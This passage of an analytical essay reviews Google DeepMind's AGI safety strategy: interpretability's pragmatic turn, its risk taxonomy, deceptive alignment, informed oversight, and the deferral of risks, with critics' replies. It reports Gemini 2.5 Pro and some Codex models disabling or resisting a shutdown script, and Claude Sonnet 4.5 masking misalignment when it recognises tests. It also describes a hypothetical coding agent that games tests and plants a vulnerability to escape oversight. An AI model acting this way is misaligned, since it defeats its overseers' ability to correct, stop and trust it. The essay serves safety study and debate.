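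Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task, and said their result would not have changed their direction without similar failures elsewhere. They stopped prioritizing basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool.

Later work supports that decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The DeepMind researchers had spent 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct a network's activity, and the results show that a fairly good reconstruction can still miss most of the features.

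### The pragmatic turn

In September 2025, Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, and said that Nanda's most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". In December, the team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers choose a goal that would help AGI go well, then a "proxy task" on current models that measures their progress towards it. They try the simplest methods first. When they explore out of curiosity, they aim to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

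Their main example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognizing when someone was testing it. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that was related to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing just one pair of prompts, and SAEs did not work better.

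This gives some support to the hope that developers can use interpretability to change a model's beliefs. But the direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehavior and caused the behavior directly. The DeepMind researchers doubted this but said it was important to check.

In a study of their own, the DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems. Requesting the next problem would cause the model to be shut down, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like the power-seeking in the threat model. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without analyzing its internals, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction had priority. Once they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. This explanation may not apply to every model, because the research group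 Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

One commenter on the post doubted that researchers could learn much about dangerous future models by testing current ones. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is". That works partly because current models don't guard against the trick. The commenter preferred to train models to imitate future problems. The reply was that an existing model is better when it is a good enough stand-in, because models trained to imitate a problem may have quirks that don't generalize. The commenter has a strong point about deceptive alignment, since a method that works only on models that don't guard against it would fail in the case the team is most worried about.

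By July 2026, the new approach had produced tools the company was using. Shah and Farquhar report that the team had helped add probes to Gemini's defenses against misuse, and was investigating suspicious behavior to find out whether a model had bad intentions. To look for misaligned reasoning, the team now relies heavily on what models write out before answering. Models need to write out their reasoning to succeed at difficult tasks, so a monitor should find useful information there. A key goal of interpretability is now to prepare for models that reason in ways people can't read.

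But the team still has no good way to test for deceptive alignment. Shah and Farquhar write that evaluations that could withstand it would be hugely important but seem very intractable.

### Did threat models correct the bet?

To some extent, the alignment team did turn its threat model into a research plan. The team originally studied interpretability to detect deception, but its researchers later admitted that in practice they were mostly pursuing a deep general understanding of networks. Returning to specific problems brought the work closer to the threat model again.

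However, researchers learned that SAEs were disappointing by comparing them with a simple baseline, not from the threat model, and the task they used was about misuse rather than misalignment. Someone who cared only about understanding networks could have run the same comparison, and the team recommends objective tests to people with that aim. Like the grokking study, the comparison provides little evidence about benefits that might come much later.

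The team's newer work on "Deep Alignment" is a clearer case of a threat model changing the research. The team used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. According to Shah and Farquhar, it now thinks current models are probably similar to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, and that near-future Gemini models might do this themselves. This change in its development model led the team to start working with the Gemini teams to align the models they were building.

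### What remains of general understanding

The 2025 paper supported basic science more strongly than the December post did. Shah and colleagues hoped that interpretability could expose misaligned systems that pass every other test, but wrote that the field was too young for this and still needed significant investment in "basic science". In the December post, eight months later, the interpretability team compared basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". The team's members disagreed about how much basic science to do but agreed that some of the field should do it. They expected too many researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

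The wider field has not settled on one approach to interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the pragmatic approach as one of six and concludes that the choice depends on a researcher's goals, resources and tolerance for uncertainty.

In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues are more cautious about agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. They consider it a worthwhile long-term bet, along with the science of deep learning and formal methods, which aim to prove properties of AI systems mathematically. But they leave all three out of their main approach, again because of time, and say they would gladly include them given enough evidence that they help.

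This makes long-term research difficult to support, because it may need years of funding before it can produce that evidence. The team still supports some theory. Its researchers on causality have proved that any generally competent agent must learn a model of its world, and that this model can in principle be identified from the agent's behavior. They hope to develop this into a general theory of how to interpret agents and practical tools for AI systems that act on their own.

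## Sorting risks by mitigation and deciding what to defer

In 2022, the group sorted threat models by what goes wrong in training and by the path from there to catastrophe. The April 2025 company paper by Shah and colleagues, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead puts two risks in the same group if similar defenses would work against both, even if the resulting disasters have little in common. Shah had already argued in 2022 that a threat model should give researchers a way to work on the problem.

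What matters most is who, if anyone, means to do harm, because stopping a malicious person takes different tools from stopping a malicious AI system:

| Risk area | What happens | Main source of the risk | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
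| Mistakes | The AI causes harm within a short series of outputs, without knowing it | The world is complicated | No, severe harm seems significantly less likely |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems together cause harm that changing any one of them would not prevent | Incentives and culture | No, each risk needs its own approach |

The areas can overlap, and they don't cover everything. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would be both misalignment and misuse, and the paper recommends combining the defenses against each.

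### What the AI "knows"

Harmful output counts as misalignment rather than a mistake if the AI knows it is causing harm, and Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly. An output is misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or its training. It counts even if the AI can't put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe to find it in the model's internal activity. An "extrinsic reason" lies in the outside world. For example, if an AI jokes about death to a user at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

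The paper's example of deceptive alignment is a coding agent. Its developers reward it based on how many of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) get deployed, so it learns to pursue deployment instead of good code. At first it writes tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less. It then slips in a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without oversight. The reasons for this behavior are intrinsic to the system, because the reward was flawed and the model has learned to evade its overseers.

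An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out, causing a blackout, because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The agent lacks a fact about the world, so this is a mistake. If the agent had the maintenance record and overloaded the line anyway, because training had rewarded it only for delivering power, the same blackout would be a case of misalignment.

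Loss of control shows how far the method departs from sorting by outcome. The first International AI Safety Report treats it as a risk of its own. Shah and colleagues split it three ways:

- **Someone deliberately causes an AI to escape control.** This is misuse, because the defenses resemble those against terrorists who want AI to help them build weapons.
- **An AI undermines control although nobody wanted it to.** This is misalignment.
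- **People gradually hand over decisions until they no longer have control.** This is a structural risk.

Most of the failures that Critch describes also become structural risks under this scheme, which puts them out of scope.

### Why the definition leads to informed oversight

The definition of misalignment suggests a way to mitigate it. If every misaligned output has a bad reason somewhere inside the AI or its training, an overseer who knew everything the AI knew would also know that reason, and would reject the output if they also judged correctly. Shah and colleagues call this principle informed oversight. Suppose an AI proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks what they are. Either the AI answers honestly, or it decides to hide them, and the overseer could in principle find the decision to hide them in the AI's internal activity.

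The argument works because the definition excludes harm that the AI did not foresee. If an AI designs a new compound that is unexpectedly destructive, learning everything the AI knew would not help. The paper classes such cases as mistakes and recommends more capable AI, keeping AI out of extreme-stakes decisions, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, and deployment in stages. These measures are sensible for a power grid but less reassuring for new technologies, because an automatic check can't recognize a danger that nobody understands yet. The paper names new technologies and military uses as the most likely settings for severe harm from a mistake.

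In *On Google's Safety Plan*, a detailed review, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection to the definition. He thinks "harm" is the wrong test, because an AI can steer the world away from what people intended without doing anything they would call harmful. He also dislikes treating alignment as the default and misalignment as the result of interference from specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. An AI might pick up an extra goal because it improves performance for a while, then keep that goal permanently. This could count as one of the paper's two causes, but Mowshowitz thinks classifying it that way explains very little.

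### How likely is deceptive alignment?

Deceptive alignment is the risk that Shah and colleagues are most concerned about. They say it requires three factors, and they rate each one:

| Factor | Rating |
|---|---|
| The AI can plan toward many different goals while in use | Very likely as capabilities grow |
| Specification gaming | Very common and hard to avoid, so training will probably reward some misaligned goal |
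| Goal misgeneralization that produces an undesirable long-term goal | Between very unlikely and plausible |

Since all three conditions are necessary, deceptive alignment can't be more likely than the least likely of them. The estimate therefore depended mostly on goal misgeneralization, the condition the team was least certain about. Researchers had seen cases of goal misgeneralization, but none that produced long-term goals.

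In the December 2025 interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Shah gave a reason to expect the lower end of that range. Companies train AI on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month. An AI that learns to cheat on such tasks should learn to maximize its reward in that time, while taking over the world makes sense only for a much longer-term goal. But he could not rule out that deception on short tasks would generalize to long ones.

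### The two strategies

To counter misuse, the developer first tests whether a model has capabilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, the developer protects the weights from theft, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, and limits risky capabilities to vetted users. A red team then tries to break these defenses. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defenses work, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does.

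The developer still uses threat models, which describe who might attack and how, to decide what level of capability should trigger the defenses. Google DeepMind does this through its Frontier Safety Framework. In 2025, Google described the framework as having "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, so it covers both of the paper's adversaries.

The main defense against misalignment is to train an aligned model. Amplified oversight provides accurate judgments of the model's behavior for use in training. "Robust training" then involves finding situations in which the model would still behave badly and adding them to the training. This addresses goal misgeneralization, the gap in the 2023 plan. The second line of defense, in case training fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider and try to limit the damage it can do.

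Zvi is most pessimistic about amplified oversight. Its stated goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Debate between two copies of a model seems like a much lower standard to him, and he writes that the whole approach "feels hopeless". He suggests that researchers could already test how well people who can't program judge code with AI help.

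On the Alignment Forum, another critic argued that debate assumes alignment, because the debaters have to want the truth. One of the paper's authors replied that debate is a game designed so that honesty is the winning strategy, whatever the debaters want. Theorems support this under certain assumptions, though he acknowledged that real training may not find the honest strategy. The judge, however, has to want the truth. The critic accepted that assumption for a human judge but not for an AI judge, which the paper allows. This objection is serious because the team wants AI help where people can't judge alone.

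### When a risk can wait

For most technologies, Shah and colleagues prefer to release a product in stages, observe what goes wrong, and fix it. This doesn't work for severe harm. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation. But precautions against severe harm from AI have to be prepared before there is clear evidence of the risk, a problem known as the evidence dilemma, so they may turn out to be useless or even counterproductive.

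The paper's answer is to divide the risks. If foreseeable improvements in AI could make a risk real, researchers should work on it now. If it would take capabilities that are not yet on the horizon, they can wait for better evidence. As a reference point, the paper uses AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Five assumptions support the approach:

1. **The current way of building AI continues.** Developers keep relying on more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms.
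2. **Human ability is not a ceiling.** Oversight can't depend on people alone.
3. **Timelines are uncertain.** Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so developers need measures they can apply quickly.
4. **Progress may accelerate.** AI systems that do research could help build better AI systems, which would do more research.
5. **Progress is approximately continuous.** Capabilities don't make large jumps when computation and research effort grow gradually.

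Deferral relies most on the fifth assumption, that capabilities grow continuously, because researchers should then see a risk approaching in time to prepare. But the assumption is about progress relative to computation and research effort, not calendar time. If AI also accelerates research, a risk could approach in small steps and still arrive within months. The paper proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well.

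Zvi calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He considers GPT-3 and GPT-4 fairly large jumps, and thinks a gradual rise in ability could cause a sudden change in behavior once a new strategy becomes workable. He wants at least a rough plan for a jump, including who can raise the alarm and what happens next. One of the paper's authors replied that the approach should handle jumps larger than those between the GPT models, and that those jumps probably looked more sudden to users than to developers. The reply doesn't address Zvi's concern about sudden changes in behavior. Shah himself told Wiblin that a model's tendency to misbehave could change considerably between versions, even though he expects its capabilities to grow smoothly.

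### What the team postponed

Goal drift is a change in an AI's goals while it is in use, for example because it reasons its way to new concepts and reinterprets its goals in terms of them. This could undo the effects of safety training. Shah and colleagues defer this risk because models in 2025 seemed far too weak at learning during use for this to happen, and because the models' design limits long chains of sequential reasoning. They recommend monitoring models' ability to learn during use to notice when the risk becomes more plausible. Goal misgeneralization is still in scope because it happens when an AI meets a new situation, not when it learns its way to a new goal.

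The team defers work on superintelligence, meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level, because nobody knows which new capabilities it would bring. By the time it arrives, the team expects aligned AI systems to do much of the work of aligning their successors. Only an aligned AI would try its best at this. The second line of defense might stop a misaligned AI from causing a disaster, but it would have trouble detecting sabotage in research that is hard to check. This limitation matters because Shah expects the company to rely on this kind of defense in the medium term when it argues that Gemini is safe for internal use.

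On a forum, a critic pressed one of the paper's authors for a plan to align superintelligence. Speaking personally, the author said that as far as he remembered, the "novel risks from superintelligence" that the paper deferred were risks other than misalignment. He thought the paper's defenses against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, but he expected surprises. His own plan was to forecast risks some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. The critic wanted the company to say openly that it had no roadmap. The author replied that the paper met the critic's own standard for a roadmap, which was to list the core problems and some plausible solutions.

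The paper leaves structural risks out of scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create, rather than because they are too distant. More evidence would not make a developer better placed to address them, so waiting for it makes little sense.

### Do the reasons still hold?

In December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that AI development had been fairly smooth, as the continuity assumption requires. He had worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine benchmark scores into a single measure of capability, which showed steady progress since 2020. He also expects the first AI systems that can do research on their own to be expensive and inefficient, so he thinks progress would take years rather than months to become explosive. If he is right, researchers should have time to see most postponed risks coming. But the average could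 rise smoothly even if one ability improved suddenly, such as the ability to learn during use, which goal drift depends on.

The paper names ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as one test of that ability. Better scores on such a test would be a reason to study goal drift sooner, though they would not show that an AI's goals change. Zvi suspected in 2025 that the team was wrong to think goal drift was far off, but he gave no evidence.

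The case for waiting has weakened most for AI that does AI research. The paper covered AI doing research much as people do, but deferred the question of what to do if such research advanced capabilities more than safety. Shah and Farquhar reported in July 2026 that the team now thinks near-future Gemini models might greatly speed up AI research, so this question may soon need an answer.

Shah acknowledged to Wiblin that safety research and capabilities research still differ in ways that matter for automation, but he expects the differences to become fairly small as AI improves. AI should then speed up both, as long as companies are willing to devote computing power to safety. He would mostly wait and adapt at that point, because nobody knows yet what automated research will look like. This is the same deferral rule the paper uses. The risk is that if he is wrong about the differences, the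 team might find out only when capabilities research is already speeding up.

### Would a better plan make much difference?

One reader on the Alignment Forum liked the plan but thought safety at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended more on whether leaders would accept measures that required moderate sacrifices. When asked what they would do differently if they ran Google DeepMind's safety team, the reader said maybe nothing.

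Shah partly agrees that planning is not the bottleneck. He told Wiblin that the team has plenty of ideas and mostly struggles to put them into practice. Gemini is a single set of weights that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed and support for many languages, and a safety change can unexpectedly interfere with any of them. The company can therefore make only a few such changes at a time. This is a real engineering problem, but it doesn't fully answer the reader's objection, because leaders could choose to accept a slower or less polished product.

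Another reader asked whether the company would stop frontier research if it could not show that its systems were safe, and whether the safety team could veto a release. The reader thought the work would not meaningfully protect anyone without both. Someone replied that a moderate safety budget could still reduce the risk a lot. Shah objects to firm commitments because the best action changes over time. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that some researchers once wanted to add alignment research to training data, while many now want to filter it out. He also thinks companies can drop their commitments, and would rather have outside experts audit them.

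A commenter on the forum version of Zvi's review complained that AI companies' safety plans never recommend anything seriously at odds with racing ahead, and suspected that a company would ignore a plan that did. The commenter also found the continuity assumption rather convenient. Another thought the assumption was reasonable, but not certain enough to support a claim that a system is safe. Someone else replied that such plans can still persuade governments to take the risks seriously.

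The complaint has some force because Shah and colleagues focused on measures that developers can easily add to current training methods, and such measures will rarely require anyone to slow down. They do warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom, and write that governance is at least as important as technical work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar point with a joke in *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025). He imagines a car buyer who is alarmed by Ford's safety warnings and turns to Chrysler, only to hear that Chrysler's trucks speed when they think nobody is watching. Clark praises Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment.

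Zvi has many criticisms of the plan, but he strongly approves of Google DeepMind publishing it. He thinks that solving misuse and misalignment would leave the world in a much better position, though still on track to lose.

### Are misuse and misalignment really different?

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment, on which the paper's strategy depends. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research at OpenAI, he argues that people will misuse AI agents by telling them to pursue a harmful goal on their own. The agent may then behave just as it would if it had chosen the goal itself.

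The defenses are similar too. Developers need to monitor both users and AI systems. Looking for an AI that will suddenly turn against its developers is much like looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. One AI sending another a secret message that makes it misbehave is much like a person using a jailbreak. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately, because defenders often don't need to know who is in charge.

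He adds that misuse poses more than one problem for governments too. Someone worried about terrorists with biological weapons may want to restrict open models, while someone more worried about misuse by states may want more of them, because states will have powerful AI anyway and open models could help defenders.

The paper groups risks together when similar defenses work against them. By that standard, Ngo is right about part of the strategy, because monitoring, access limits and red-teaming work in both areas, which is a reason to merge them. The case for merging is weaker in training. Teaching a model to refuse a terrorist's request doesn't ensure that it has the goals its developers intended, and informed oversight addresses only the problem of goals. A developer could reasonably distinguish the two areas in training and largely ignore the distinction when limiting damage.

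### Harm that nobody intends

The argument against setting structural risks aside is that solving the other problems might not be enough. Zvi expects that even if many superintelligent AI systems all follow the spirit of their users' requests, competition will soon leave people with no decisions to make, and eventually with no place in the world. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Smaller harms can also add up, for example if every AI slightly damages the environment. The paper's two strategies would not prevent these harms, because no user is malicious and no AI is misaligned.

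Zvi also describes a version with only one person, who follows an AI's advice so often that they lose the ability to run their own life. This case doesn't fit the paper's definition of a structural risk well, because the definition requires many people, organizations or AI systems. One of Zvi's readers replied that most people run their lives badly and would benefit from such advice.

Shah and colleagues list gradual loss of control among the structural risks. They expect better alignment methods to help, because governments could then require AI systems to follow rules that are hard to state exactly. But they define structural risks as developing slowly enough that "in principle there is plenty of time" to respond, which fits poorly with their assumption that progress may accelerate. Shah told Wiblin that AI may speed up technical safety research without doing the same for governance, partly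 because people who work on governance may not want to use AI. Speeding up governance is one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers.
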